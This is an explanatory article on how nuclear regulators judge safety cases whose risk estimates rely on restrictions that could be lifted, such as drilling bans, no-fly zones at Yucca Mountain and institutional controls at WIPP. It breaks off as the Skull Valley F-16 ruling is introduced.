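# How regulators audit safety cases whose risk estimate depends on a restriction that may be lifted

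## What a safety case is, and when it depends on a restriction

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The applicant (the operator or developer that needs approval for the system) makes the case, and an auditor (a regulator, licensing board or independent reviewer) judges it. Safety cases developed in high-hazard industries such as nuclear power and have since spread to cars, hospitals, high-rise buildings and, most recently, AI models.

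Some safety cases contain a risk estimate that is low only because a restriction is in force. A restriction is any rule, agreement or technical limit that forbids or prevents an activity that would raise the risk. For example, a nuclear operator may put the risk of an air crash close to zero because aircraft are banned from flying over the site. A legislature can lift a restriction by repealing a ban, an air force by redrawing its training routes, and a company by dropping its own policy. The estimate is then out of date, even though the plant has not changed. An auditor therefore has to decide, while the restriction is still in force, how far to rely on it.

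### The parts of a safety case

Under the British Ministry of Defence (MOD) glossary entry *Safety Case*, a safety case's argument must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". If the system leaves that environment, the argument no longer applies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, but *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) reports that people more commonly trace the method to the 1990 public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster on an offshore oil platform.

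The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, expects a safety case to provide a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence, as set out in *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors. A claim is an assertion that the applicant can show to be true with appropriate confidence. ONR's example is that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of radioactive products, in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. The argument is the reasoning that supports the claim. In this example, it might compare the temperatures the fuel can reach with the temperature at which its casing fails. The evidence supports that reasoning and can include test results, engineering calculations and operating records. ONR does not require a particular notation or layout.

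Two further parts, the scope and the assumptions, matter most for restrictions. ONR asks the applicant to state which site, facility or activity the case covers and any limits to its validity, including time periods, assumptions and other conditions. It also wants the applicant to identify the key assumptions, give the basis for each, and show how much the risk estimate would change if one turned out to be wrong.

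The applicant owns the safety case, even if consultants draft it. Under British nuclear law, the operator has the legal duty to produce an adequate case. The operator is also supposed to be its main user, because the case sets the limits within which staff run the plant. Every nuclear site licence includes standard conditions on safety cases. Condition 23 requires the operator to produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and condition 15 requires it to review the case periodically. ONR would want a robust justification for any interval between reviews longer than ten years, but a political ban could be lifted much sooner than that.

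ONR's inspectors then assess the case without redoing the work. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft not yet in force, tells them to sample, and to focus where the hazard or the uncertainty is greatest. So an unremarkable sentence about a small risk may well get little attention.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 service personnel, shows what can go wrong when nobody challenges such sentences. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal and that operators at the aircraft's own base did not know it existed. According to ONR's summary, the general faults he listed include writing a safety case to argue that an aircraft is safe without ever asking what might make it unsafe.

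### A claim that holds only while a ban does

Suppose that an applicant wants to build a nuclear plant in a region with gas in the rock below, and that the law forbids drilling within 20 kilometres of the site. The applicant writes:

> No drilling takes place within 20 kilometres of the plant. The risk from earthquakes caused by drilling is therefore negligible.

The first sentence reads like a description of the landscape, much as one might write that there is no volcano nearby. But there is no drilling because there is a law. With the hidden condition spelled out, the passage becomes:

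> The risk from earthquakes caused by drilling is negligible as long as the law forbids drilling within 20 kilometres of the plant, drillers obey it, and it covers every kind of drilling that could cause a damaging earthquake there.

This is a conditional claim, meaning it is true only while a named restriction holds. The short version was also conditional but left the condition out, so an auditor reading quickly would have no reason to ask about it.

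The example is invented but plausible. Stuart Haszeldine, of the University of Edinburgh, reports that three boreholes in England each triggered earthquakes when a company used them for fracking (pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack the rock). The largest reached magnitude 2.9, small by the standards of natural earthquakes, and the government at the time imposed a moratorium. DrillOrDrop's *Campaigners accuse regulator of failing to assess fracking risk to nuclear station* (2019) describes a dispute about this hazard at Hinkley Point, a nuclear site in Somerset.

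Some invented numbers show what the ban does to the estimate. Let *n* be the number of wells that companies drill near the plant each year, and *p* the chance that any one well sets off an earthquake strong enough to damage it. The expected frequency of such earthquakes is

*F* = *n* × *p*.

Suppose there would be ten wells a year without the ban, and *p* is 1 in 50,000. Then *F* is 10/50,000 a year, or one damaging earthquake in 5,000 years. With the ban, *n* and *F* are both zero. The ban changes only *n*, and does not make the rock more stable or the plant stronger.

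That difference determines how much engineering the applicant has to do. Under ONR's draft principles, a man-made hazard with a best-estimate frequency above 1 in 100,000 a year belongs in the design basis, the set of events that the plant's safety measures must be able to cope with, unless its consequences would be small even with no protection. A frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year is twenty times that threshold. The ban brings the frequency below the threshold, so an auditor who accepts that the hazard is "negligible" lets the applicant leave earthquakes from drilling out of the design basis and build a cheaper plant. Natural earthquakes stay in the design basis as a separate hazard.

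A restriction differs from other assumptions in a safety case, such as that the local wind records are representative. A person or a body can decide to end it, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with the plant. In the diagrams that Fenn and colleagues use, a claim is linked to a "context" box that records the circumstances in which it is true. Their example is an insulin pump that is adequately safe "for routine use", where the box defines routine use for different patients and places. They propose marking any context box that must be maintained once the system is running, and adding a separate argument to show that the circumstances still hold. For pumps in hospital, that argument draws on written procedures and audit reports, and for patients at home, it draws on training and follow-up checks. The drilling ban would need the same kind of marker, and a named person whose job is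 to check on the ban.

### Three ways the condition can fail

The long version of the applicant's claim has three clauses after "as long as", and each can turn out false.

Parliament may lift the restriction by repealing the ban or cutting its radius from 20 kilometres to 5. Companies then drill lawfully, and in the example *n* goes back towards ten and *F* towards 1 in 5,000. Such a change usually happens publicly and on a known date, so an auditor who is watching can anticipate it. It also tends to be large, since a repeal allows every company to drill at once.

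Somebody may break the restriction while it is in force, for example a company that drills without permission, or starts outside the zone and steers the well under it. One unlawful well every twenty years, at the same *p*, would give a frequency of one in a million a year, still well below ONR's line, so occasional breaches may change the estimate little. But breaches are harder to notice than a repeal, and an auditor needs different evidence about them: who patrols the zone, how quickly they would find a rig, and what has happened to offenders.

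The restriction may also never have covered the activity that causes the harm. Perhaps the law forbids drilling for oil and gas but not for geothermal heat, and companies sink two geothermal wells a year near the plant. If these wells carry the same *p*, *F* is 1 in 25,000, four times over the line, and has been since the applicant signed the safety case. Monitoring for legal changes or violations would not reveal the error, because nobody has changed the law or broken it. The remedy is to list everything that could cause the harm, and only then check the text of the ban against the list. Fenn and colleagues ask for something close to this in the insulin pump case, where the list of credible hazards needs an argument that it was complete at the design stage and another that staff will spot new hazards as they arise.

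Lifting is the hardest of these failures to judge in advance, and the one an applicant can do least about by running the plant well. Past breaches give some evidence about future ones, and a careful reader can find a gap in a statute today, but neither the record of breaches nor the text of the statute shows whether a legislature will still want a ban in fifteen years.

### Who can lift the restriction

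How worried an auditor should be about lifting depends a good deal on whose decision it would be.

Sometimes the restriction is the applicant's own rule. A plant may limit how much fuel staff keep in one building, or how many hours anyone spends beside a hazardous tank. Estimates of the risk to workers often assume time limits of this kind, and ONR's draft principles call for formal control measures to support those assumptions, and for calculations that allow for the measures failing. The applicant usually has a motive to relax its own rules, since they cost money, but it is also the only party the auditor can bind. The auditor can make the rule a licence condition, a binding term of the approval, so that the applicant breaches its approval if it changes the rule without consent.

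When the auditor itself imposed the restriction, such as a cap on a reactor's power, nobody can lift it without the auditor's knowledge, and the auditor can ask for a new analysis before agreeing to a change. The main danger is that the auditor forgets that a safety case depends on the restriction. A regulator that relaxes a general rule needs to know which safety cases relied on it.

Third parties control the drilling ban and most flight bans and planning controls. A legislature or an air force is not a party to the approval and may not know that a safety case depends on its rule. The applicant cannot stop it from lifting the rule, and in general neither can the auditor. ONR defines external hazards as those that arise outside the site and over which the operator has little or no control. Peter Ford points out in a paper on such hazards that operators should first limit a hazard at its source,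 but they cannot do this for an external hazard at an existing site, so they have only protection and mitigation left. ONR itself has little more control. It asks planning authorities to consult it on developments near nuclear sites, but the authorities make the decision.

American reviewers have long sorted applicants' claims in roughly this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires an exclusion area around every reactor, within which the operator must have authority over all activities, including the power to remove people and property. The area must be large enough that a person at its edge for two hours after the assumed accident would receive no more than a set dose, and that calculation is of little use if the operator cannot keep people out. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1996), a draft revision of its staff manual, the reviewer first finds out what the operator's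 authority rests on. If the applicant owns all the land outright, including mineral rights, the reviewer can accept the claim immediately. If the authority rests on anything else, such as a lease, an easement or a contract, the reviewer must send the papers to the agency's lawyers for a written opinion. If the area includes a lake or river that the public uses, the applicant must have arrangements with the public body that controls the water. The applicant may not load fuel until all of this is complete.

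Whoever owns the mineral rights can refuse to let anyone drill. If an applicant bought the rights under the surrounding land, the restriction would be its own rather than a third party's, and the auditor could write it into the licence. This is feasible for an exclusion area but much less so for a circle 20 kilometres in radius. Dividing control over drilling can also help the applicant. If drilling needs both a national licence and local planning permission, two bodies have to change their minds before it can start, although a sharp rise in gas prices might well persuade both.

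A licence condition ordering the applicant to keep the drilling ban in force would have no effect, because the applicant cannot stop Parliament from lifting the ban. At most, a condition could require the applicant to monitor the ban and act when it changes. Auditors and engineers have taken three positions on how to treat such a restriction. One is to accept the restriction and make the approval valid only while it lasts. A more cautious position is to limit the credit for the restriction (the reduction in estimated risk that the applicant may claim for it) to what the applicant can prove, and to allow that credit only for a limited time. The strictest is to require the applicant to show that the plant would be safe without any restriction.

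## The view that a restriction counts if the approval is bound to it

On the most accommodating of the three positions, an outside restriction such as a drilling ban is like a bridge's weight limit or an airliner's speed limit. Everything engineers build is safe only within limits that somebody has to enforce, and an auditor who refused credit for every limit that people might ignore or raise could never approve anything. The auditor therefore accepts the restriction, writes it into the approval and controls any change to it. If the restriction ends, the approval no longer covers the operation, and the applicant must stop or make a new case.

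The main attraction of this view is that the auditor does not have to predict whether the ban will last. If the approval is bound to the ban, the auditor only has to notice when the ban ends and act before the extra risk adds up. People who know why the ban ended and how many wells companies intend to drill then decide what to do next. If the auditor instead refuses to credit the ban, the applicant has to reinforce its plant against earthquakes that no driller can lawfully cause, using money it could have spent on hazards the plant faces now. Writing the ban into the approval also states a hidden condition openly and makes someone answerable for it.

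### Operating rules under Licence Condition 23

British nuclear sites already treat many of the assumptions in a safety case this way. Condition 23 of the site licence requires the operator to produce a safety case that identifies the conditions and limits necessary for safety. The licence calls these operating rules, and the operator must comply with them at all times. Breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence, so an assumption in an engineer's calculation can become legally binding.

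Suppose a safety case for a spent fuel pond shows that the fuel stays cool as long as the water is at least four metres deep. Four metres then becomes an operating rule. Under condition 24 the operator must have written instructions that put its operating rules into practice, so it tells staff, for example, to read a gauge every shift and top up the pond at 4.5 metres. ONR can require the operator to submit a rule for approval, and once ONR has approved it, the operator cannot alter it without ONR's consent. An operator that wants to run the pond at 3.5 metres must first show that the fuel would be safe at that depth.

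Here the operator controls everything the rule depends on: the pond, the gauge and the staff. A flight ban is harder to handle this way, because an operating rule governs the operator's own operations and the operator does not fly the aircraft. American regulators faced this difficulty at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

### The crash estimate for Yucca Mountain

The US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed to bury up to 70,000 tonnes of spent fuel and other highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas. An aircraft could not harm waste deep in the tunnels, but it could hit the buildings and open-air pads where the waste would first arrive. These would be near the tunnel entrance, called the North Portal, and the US Air Force trains fighter pilots on a range whose edge is a few miles away. In 2003, the Las Vegas Sun's *Potential plane crashes seen as Yucca threat*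 reported on a newly declassified DOE study of the hazard, which had reached no conclusion about how likely a crash was. The paper's editorial *Crash go the Yucca chariots*, published the same year, quoted the politician Jim Gibbons as saying that only a no-fly zone would deal with the danger, and warned that such a zone would severely hamper the work of Nellis Air Force Base.

DOE chose the no-fly zone. In its safety case, DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR* (short for safety analysis report), it claimed credit for six restrictions:

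- no fixed-wing aircraft below 14,000 feet within 9 kilometres (5.6 miles) of the North Portal;
- no more than 1,000 fixed-wing overflights a year above that height, within the same circle;
- straight and level flight only for those overflights, with no manoeuvring;
- no aircraft carrying bombs or other ordnance within the circle;
- no electronic jamming within the circle;
- no helicopters within 0.8 kilometres of the facilities that handle or store waste.

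With these in place, DOE could leave aircraft crashes out of the accidents that its buildings had to withstand, provided the estimated frequency was low enough. Under the NRC's rules for the repository, an applicant may leave out an accident sequence if the chance of its happening before the repository closes is below 1 in 10,000. DOE planned to have waste on the surface for at most fifty years, which gives a threshold of

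1/10,000 ÷ 50 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year,

or two crashes in a million years.

DOE's contractor worked out the frequency. Bechtel SAIC's *Frequency Analysis of Aircraft Hazards for License Application* (2007) put it at 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ a year, less than a third of the threshold. The total has three parts:

| Where the aircraft are flying | Crashes a year into the surface facilities | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
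| Military flights outside the restricted circle | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 81% |
| Permitted overflights above the circle | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 14% |
| Beatty Corridor, a busy air route to the southwest | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4% |

The restrictions lower this estimate by limiting how many aircraft fly over the site and by letting the contractor use a lower crash rate for each flight. To estimate that rate, Bechtel SAIC collected Air Force accident reports from around the world. Because pilots over the circle may not manoeuvre, it excluded mid-air collisions, losses of control in a turn and crashes into high ground. It also excluded accidents involving a "piddle pack", a device for urinating in the cockpit, on the grounds that a pilot who loosens his straps to use one is not in normal straight flight. If the Air Force kept to 1,000 flights a year but began to practise combat on them, the contractor would have to put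 many of these accidents back into the count.

DOE's figures also allow a rough estimate of the risk with no restrictions at all. Over the Air Force's training areas, 18 aircraft crashed in 16.5 years, which comes to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ crashes a year for each square mile. The surface facilities present a target of 0.33 square miles. If pilots trained over the mountain as they do over an average part of the range, the expected frequency would be

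7.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.33 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year,

about twelve times the threshold. So the restrictions decide whether DOE has to design its buildings for a crash.

For the Beatty Corridor, the contractor used a standard model in which the chance that a failing aircraft comes down away from its route falls exponentially with distance. To test how much the result depended on its assumptions, it applied the slowest rate of decline to every type of aircraft. The corridor's contribution rose about twentyfold and the total reached 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year, still a little over half the threshold.

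Another calculation gave the number of extra flights, by pilots ignoring the restricted airspace, that would bring the total up to the threshold. In the published figures, a thousand permitted overflights contribute 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year. At that rate, it would take roughly 16,600 more overflights to use up the remaining 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. It would take fewer if the intruders flew low or manoeuvred sharply. Even so, occasional breaches would be far less likely than an end to the restrictions to push the total over the threshold.

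### Aircraft that fail outside the circle

By far the largest part of the estimate comes from aircraft that had no permission to enter the circle and did not intend to. NRC staff concentrated on these aircraft. Their objection appears in the question that DOE answered in 2009 in *RAI Volume 2, Chapter 2.1.1.3, First Set, Number 9* (an RAI is a regulator's request for additional information). DOE had used the distance between the point of ejection and the point of impact to estimate how far a stricken aircraft might travel. That distance is usually short. But the staff wrote that about a quarter of military accidents begin with engine failure, and that a pilot whose engine fails is trained to climb a little, glide and try to restart it before ejecting.

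An F-16 fighter glides 8.4 feet forward for every foot of height it loses. If its engine fails at 2,000 feet and it gains about 3,000 feet in the initial climb, it can glide about 8 miles. From a more typical height of about 3 miles, it can glide about 25. The restricted circle has a radius of 5.6 miles, so most aircraft that lost an engine outside it could reach the waste buildings. The staff thought DOE should count most of these crashes as though the circle did not exist.

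DOE replied that its crash density came from the places where aircraft had hit the ground, so any gliding had already happened. It added that pilots in trouble head for an airfield, and that none of the nearest airfields would take them over Yucca Mountain. DOE did not claim credit for such steering, and a licensing board had recently refused that credit to the Private Fuel Storage project in Utah. The point about impact sites is a fair defence of the density, but it does not justify the next step, in which DOE used the ejection distances to work out how many crashes outside the circle would carry over into it. That step lowers the contribution from outside flights about fiftyfold, from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷.

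DOE then offered a calculation without the disputed factor. It started from the assumption that crashes are a tenth as dense within 30 miles of the mountain as over the training areas, and updated this with the record, in which all 18 crashes had happened farther away. In effect, the starting assumption counted as 11.1 imaginary crashes, of which 1.1 fell within the 30 miles. Adding the 18 real ones gives

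1.1 ÷ (11.1 + 18) ≈ 0.038.

The density near the mountain was therefore about 3.8% of the density over the training areas, and the crash frequency was about 1 × 10⁻⁶ a year, half the threshold. A calculation that treated engine failures separately gave 4.8% and, after rounding, the same frequency.

This answers the objection about gliding but makes the estimate depend on a new condition. The starting assumption of a tenth would, on its own, give 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is over the threshold. DOE gets below the threshold because no military aircraft had crashed within 30 miles, leaving aside the Beatty Corridor, and DOE itself attributed that record to the Air Force's habit of training elsewhere. None of the six restrictions requires the Air Force to keep doing so. They extend only 9 kilometres, and the helicopter rule extends less. The largest term in the estimate therefore depends on military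 flying between 6 and 30 miles from the mountain staying as light as it was, a condition DOE had not written down.

NRC staff had seen part of this problem two years earlier. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Feedback* (2007) noted that DOE had not explained how it would justify its uniform crash density without allowing for growth at Nellis or for new types of aircraft. Oddly, Bechtel SAIC had multiplied current traffic in the Beatty Corridor by five to allow for growth, although the corridor contributes only 4% of the total, but made no such allowance for military flights outside the circle, which contribute 81%. DOE answered that it had taken the density from busier airspace, so it was already too high for the area around the mountain, which may be right. To push the total past the threshold, the contribution from outside flights would have to grow almost fourfold on the original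 method, or roughly double on DOE's alternative. A change of mission at one air base might cause that much growth within fifty years.

### The conditions the staff proposed

Circumstances can change after a safety case is submitted, as they did during this licensing process. DOE applied in June 2008, asked to withdraw the application in March 2010 and closed its waste office that September. In 2013 a federal court ordered the NRC to resume its review. Volume 5 of NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes*, published in January 2015, sets out the staff's proposed terms for an approval and warns that some information in the application was no longer accurate.

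Condition 4 in the staff's table requires DOE to notify the staff in writing, before starting construction, that the agreements for all six flight restrictions are in place. The stated purpose is to confirm that the technical basis for excluding aircraft crashes "remain[s] valid". The staff thus accepted the crash estimate and made the approval depend on the assumptions behind it, as this view recommends. They could not take the agreements as given, because in 2007 DOE was still waiting on an application to the Federal Aviation Administration and on proposed legislation.

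For later changes the staff relied on two NRC regulations. Under the first, 10 CFR 63.32(c), a construction authorization has to restrict changes to the repository, sorted into three grades by their importance to public safety:

- In the strictest grade, DOE must give 60 days' notice, the public must have 30 days' notice of a chance to ask for a hearing, and the Commission (the NRC's governing body) must approve the change beforehand.
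- In the middle grade, DOE must give 60 days' notice and obtain approval beforehand.
- In the lightest grade, DOE must give 60 days' notice and needs approval only if the Commission orders it.

The staff put nothing in the strictest grade. The middle grade covers any change to land controls in the region around the repository that bears on emergency plans, radiation safety during operation, or preventing human acts that could let the waste escape, such as later drilling a well into the repository. DOE could not, for example, give up control of a strip of land and tell the NRC afterwards. The lightest grade covers changes to the programme for monitoring and maintaining the tunnels.

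The other regulation, 10 CFR 63.44, sorts changes to the repository's design and procedures. DOE may make a change without asking if it leaves the conditions of the authorization alone and passes seven tests. Four of them ask whether the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in

- the frequency of an accident sequence that the safety case has analysed;
- the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions;
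- the consequences of such an accident sequence;
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

DOE also needs approval if the change makes possible a new type of accident sequence or release, or a malfunction with a new kind of result, or if it departs from the safety case's calculation methods.

These tests compare the changed design with the one the NRC reviewed, whether or not the result is still below a safety threshold. Suppose DOE made its buildings 50% larger and so raised the crash frequency from 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ to about 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year. That is well under 2 × 10⁻⁶, but it would be hard to call the increase minimal. The regulation doesn't define "minimal" numerically, so DOE has to judge. For these comparisons, the staff defined the safety case as the 2008 application, as updated by DOE in 2009, plus those written answers to staff questions on which the NRC relied. DOE therefore could not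 change the baseline during construction by editing its own report. Including the answers matters because they contain part of DOE's defence of its crash estimate.

### Land and water

The staff found that, subject to their conditions, DOE met all but two of the requirements. DOE did not own or control the land for the repository as the regulations require, and it lacked certain water rights. A supplement to its environmental study was also unfinished. For these reasons the staff did not recommend authorization "at this time". Power Magazine's *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report* described this more broadly, as advice against building the repository.

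The staff ruled out adding a condition that DOE obtain the land and water before it started construction, although they had done something similar for the flight agreements. They wrote that their proposed conditions "do not represent an approach for addressing" the requirements that DOE had not met.

The two cases differ because the regulations require an applicant to own and control the land but do not require a no-fly zone. DOE has to show that it has properly dealt with the hazard of aircraft crashes, and it chose the zone as one way to do so, though it could have built stronger buildings instead. A condition can therefore hold DOE to the assumption it chose, but it cannot excuse DOE from a requirement it failed to meet.

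A regulator willing to bind an approval to a restriction may still insist that the applicant already hold the most important controls. DOE could not obtain those controls on its own. Congress would have had to withdraw the land from other uses, and the state of Nevada, which opposed the repository, decided on the water permits.

### What a condition can and cannot bind

Other entries in the same table show how well a licence condition works when the applicant controls the restriction. DOE had not shown that it could safely handle certain kinds of fuel and container, including commercial mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. Under the proposed conditions, DOE may not accept them without prior NRC approval. In any request, it must show either that its existing analysis covers the new material or that a new analysis proves the material safe. DOE can always comply with these conditions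 because it decides what to accept.

The flight condition is weaker because it relied on an agreement with the Air Force, and the NRC could not have penalised the Air Force for ending it. DOE did have some power over the airspace. According to Bechtel SAIC's 2006 revision of its crash analysis, the North Portal lay beneath the restricted airspace of the Nevada Test Site, which DOE controlled and the Air Force used by agreement. The contractor had also changed the size of the proposed flight zone more than once as the analysis developed, treating it much like a design dimension.

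The conditions leave a gap if an agreement lapses after construction. Condition 4 requires one notification, before construction, and does not cover a lapse five years later. The 60-day rule applies to changes that "the licensee" makes, not to decisions by the Air Force. The seven tests of 10 CFR 63.44 might not apply to such a decision either, because they cover changes in the repository's design or procedures, and a new training route does not change either. It is also not clear that land controls include an agreement about airspace.

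Two other conditions narrow the gap. Condition 13 allows DOE to build only in accordance with the statements and commitments in its safety case, so if the flight restrictions described there were lifted, the NRC could argue that DOE was in breach. DOE would also need a second licence before it brought any waste to the site, and would have to update its application to get it. An aircraft crash matters only when there is waste on the surface, so the NRC would have a chance to look again before the risk begins. After that, there could be waste on the surface for up to fifty years, and the conditions on the construction authorization include no further check specifically on the flight agreements.

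A better-drafted condition could close much of the gap by specifying what the applicant must do when the third party acts. "DOE shall accept no more waste if the Air Force withdraws from the agreement, and shall notify the NRC within a week" is enforceable because DOE can do both without anyone's help. It is a British-style operating rule, triggered by the loss of the restriction. Yucca Mountain would have needed a second trigger, perhaps based on an annual count of military flights within 30 miles, because the largest part of the risk came from outside the circle.

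Whether such a rule protects anyone depends on how quickly the applicant can make the site safe. DOE's figures give some idea of the time available. Fifty years at 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ a year would use up about 30% of the 1 in 10,000 chance that marks the threshold. If the Air Force then treated the mountain as an average part of its range, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the remaining 70% would last a little under three years. That would be ample time for an applicant that can switch something off, but it might not have been enough for DOE. The *Las Vegas Sun* editorial predicted that trucks and trains would always deliver waste faster than staff could put it underground. Refusing new deliveries would stop more waste from accumulating, but the containers already on the pads would stay exposed until DOE buried them, moved them or built something over them.

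The regulator also has to be willing to enforce the rule. By the time the Air Force wants its airspace back, the applicant may have spent billions on the site, and power stations across the country may be relying on it to take their fuel. The regulator would have to halt operations there because of a decision by another part of the government, and it would face heavy pressure to accept a revised estimate instead.

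## The view that a restriction earns only limited and proven credit

That pressure is a reason to decide before construction, when the auditor can still easily refuse, how much credit to give a restriction. On this more cautious view, the applicant gets credit only for what it can show the restriction does, and only for a stated time. Any further reduction in risk has to come from elsewhere, such as stronger buildings or a better site.

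The case for this view rests on how institutions behave over long periods. An agency merges with another and loses its files, a budget cut removes the guards, or a new government wants the gas. A licence condition that tells someone to watch the restriction has the same problem, since the watcher works for an institution too. Regulators use the term "institutional control" for a protection that depends on people continuing to do something. The speaker who opened a 2001 session of an NRC advisory committee called it a "particularly thorny issue", because it has to go on for as long as there is something to control. For plutonium that means tens of thousands of years, far longer than the 250 years the United States has existed.

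The applicant should also bear the burden of proving that the restriction works, because it gains from the credit immediately, while the people exposed if the restriction fails may not have been born yet. The applicant is also well placed to gather the evidence. If that evidence is thin, the auditor should refuse the credit, even though the restriction may well hold.

### The 100-year limit

American rules for radioactive waste put this view into law. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued disposal standards, 40 CFR Part 191, for spent fuel, high-level waste and transuranic waste (waste contaminated with elements heavier than uranium, chiefly plutonium). The standards limit how much radioactivity may escape over 10,000 years. To show compliance, the applicant carries out a "performance assessment", which calculates the probability of releases of different sizes. Releases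 with more than a 1 in 10 chance of occurring must stay below a set limit, and rarer ones, down to a chance of 1 in 1,000, may reach ten times that limit. EPA expected the more likely releases to result mainly from people accidentally disturbing the waste, for example by drilling into it.

The standards give different credit to active and passive controls. The Code of Federal Regulations defines active controls to include maintaining the site, cleaning up releases and controlling access by any means other than passive controls. Passive controls are permanent markers, public records, government ownership and regulations on the use of land or resources. For example, a guard who turns back a drilling crew is an active control, and the law that forbids the crew to drill is a passive one.

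Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* (2014), the operator should maintain active controls for as long as practicable, but a performance assessment may not count "any contributions from active institutional controls" beyond the first century after disposal. The assessment must therefore calculate the risk as if the government then stopped guarding the site, even if it continues. Guidance printed with the standards commits the federal government to keeping ownership of every such site, but under that guidance, too, the assessment may not count its guards after the first century.

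An applicant also has to justify any credit within that century. EPA's criteria for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, require the applicant to describe each control in detail, including its location and how long it will last. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Active institutional controls*, the applicant must then use that description to support any claim about how well the control works.

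EPA explained in the Federal Register in September 1985 that it did not think such controls were reliable enough over the very long periods for which the waste stays dangerous. It wanted the site and the engineering to isolate the waste instead. EPA did not calculate the 100-year limit. Its earlier draft had allowed reliance on active controls for "a few hundred years", but many commenters thought that too long, so EPA went back to the 100 years it had suggested in 1978, which most commenters had supported at the time.

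The NRC set a similar limit for low-level waste, the less radioactive material that operators bury near the surface. Under 10 CFR 61.59, the landowner or custodial agency must control access to the site, monitor it and pay for its upkeep, but "institutional controls may not be relied upon for more than 100 years". That period starts when the site operator hands control to the owner, whereas EPA's starts at disposal. The NRC's limit also covers institutional controls in general, while EPA treats passive ones separately. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1982) lists how long to trust active government controls among the "more judgmental aspects" of the rule, which four regional workshops had helped with.

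### Partial credit for laws and markers

A drilling ban is a passive control, so it can earn credit for longer than a guard can, but never full credit. EPA reasoned in the Federal Register that society as a whole would probably remember a repository and could stop anyone from systematically exploiting the site, but that some individuals would still overlook or misread the markers and records. It pointed out that exploratory drillers already stray into places they would clearly have avoided if they had checked existing information.

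The criteria for the New Mexico repository require evidence for such credit and limit it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Passive institutional controls*, EPA may let DOE assume a lower chance of intrusion if DOE shows that intruders will still find and understand the controls for the period it claims. The credit can last no more than several hundred years and may shrink over time, and EPA may grant less than DOE requests. DOE may not assume that passive controls reduce the chance of intrusion to zero, however good its evidence.

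Under these rules, the applicant in the earlier drilling example could not call a repository's risk negligible just because the law forbade drilling. It would have to estimate how many people would drill anyway, and for the period beyond several hundred years it would have to leave the ban out of the estimate.

### Drilling at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

DOE buries transuranic waste from making nuclear weapons at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), about 650 metres down in a bed of salt near Carlsbad. The surrounding Delaware Basin is rich in oil and gas. Congress has set aside 16 square miles around the repository, and oil companies generally may not drill there. The performance assessment must estimate how many will drill there once nobody is guarding the land.

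EPA's criteria for WIPP answer it from the historical record. DOE counts the deep holes (2,150 feet or more) that companies drilled anywhere in the basin over the previous hundred years, divides by the basin's area, and assumes that drilling continues at that rate, at random times and places, for the rest of the 10,000 years. For its 1996 application DOE counted about 10,800 holes in about 23,100 square kilometres:

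10,800 ÷ 23,100 ≈ 0.468 holes per square kilometre in a century,

or 46.8 in 10,000 years. Almost all of those holes were drilled where drilling was legal. The calculation therefore treats the repository, once its first century is over, as ordinary oil country.

DOE must apply for recertification every five years and updates the count each time. The rate rose to 67.3 in the 2014 application and 99.0 in the 2019 application, more than double the original figure, as companies drilled more wells in the basin. EPA's 1985 guidance suggested 30 holes per square kilometre as the most anyone need assume for a repository near sedimentary rock. EPA regarded the guidance's assumptions as the most pessimistic that would be reasonable, but actual drilling in the basin turned out to be three times as dense.

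DOE also asked for credit for its planned markers and records. In its 1996 application, DOE assumed that they would prevent 99% of intrusions from year 100 to year 700. EPA refused the credit when it certified WIPP in May 1998, chiefly because DOE had not derived the figure through formal expert elicitation, in which independent experts give probabilities and explain them. EPA allowed DOE to ask again with better evidence. It also made progress on the markers a condition of the certification, so DOE must put them up even though it receives no credit for them.

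A rough way to gauge how much was at stake is to calculate how many holes drillers would be expected to sink into a tenth of a square kilometre of waste rooms over 10,000 years.

| Assumption | Expected holes |
|---|---|
| 1996 rate, no credit for any control | 4.68 |
| 1996 rate, no drilling for the first 100 years | 4.63 |
| 1996 rate, with DOE's claim for markers added | 4.36 |
| 2019 rate, no drilling for the first 100 years | 9.80 |

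Guarding the site for a century prevents 1% of the expected boreholes, and the markers would have prevented about another 6%. These figures somewhat understate the value of the guards and markers, because the waste is most radioactive in the early centuries. The growth of the oil industry changed the estimate far more than any decision about credit did. EPA could certify WIPP without the markers because the salt provides most of the containment.

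### The F-16s over Skull Valley

The most detailed American ruling on proof concerns a much shorter period and a hazard from aircraft. Private Fuel Storage, a group of electricity companies, wanted to store up to 4,000 casks of spent fuel in the open on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, about 50 miles southwest of Salt Lake City, until a permanent repository was ready. F-16 fighters from Hill Air Force Base flew down the valley on their way to a training range. After a nine-week trial, the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board ruled on the hazard in its *Partial Initial Decision* (2003), LBP-03-04.

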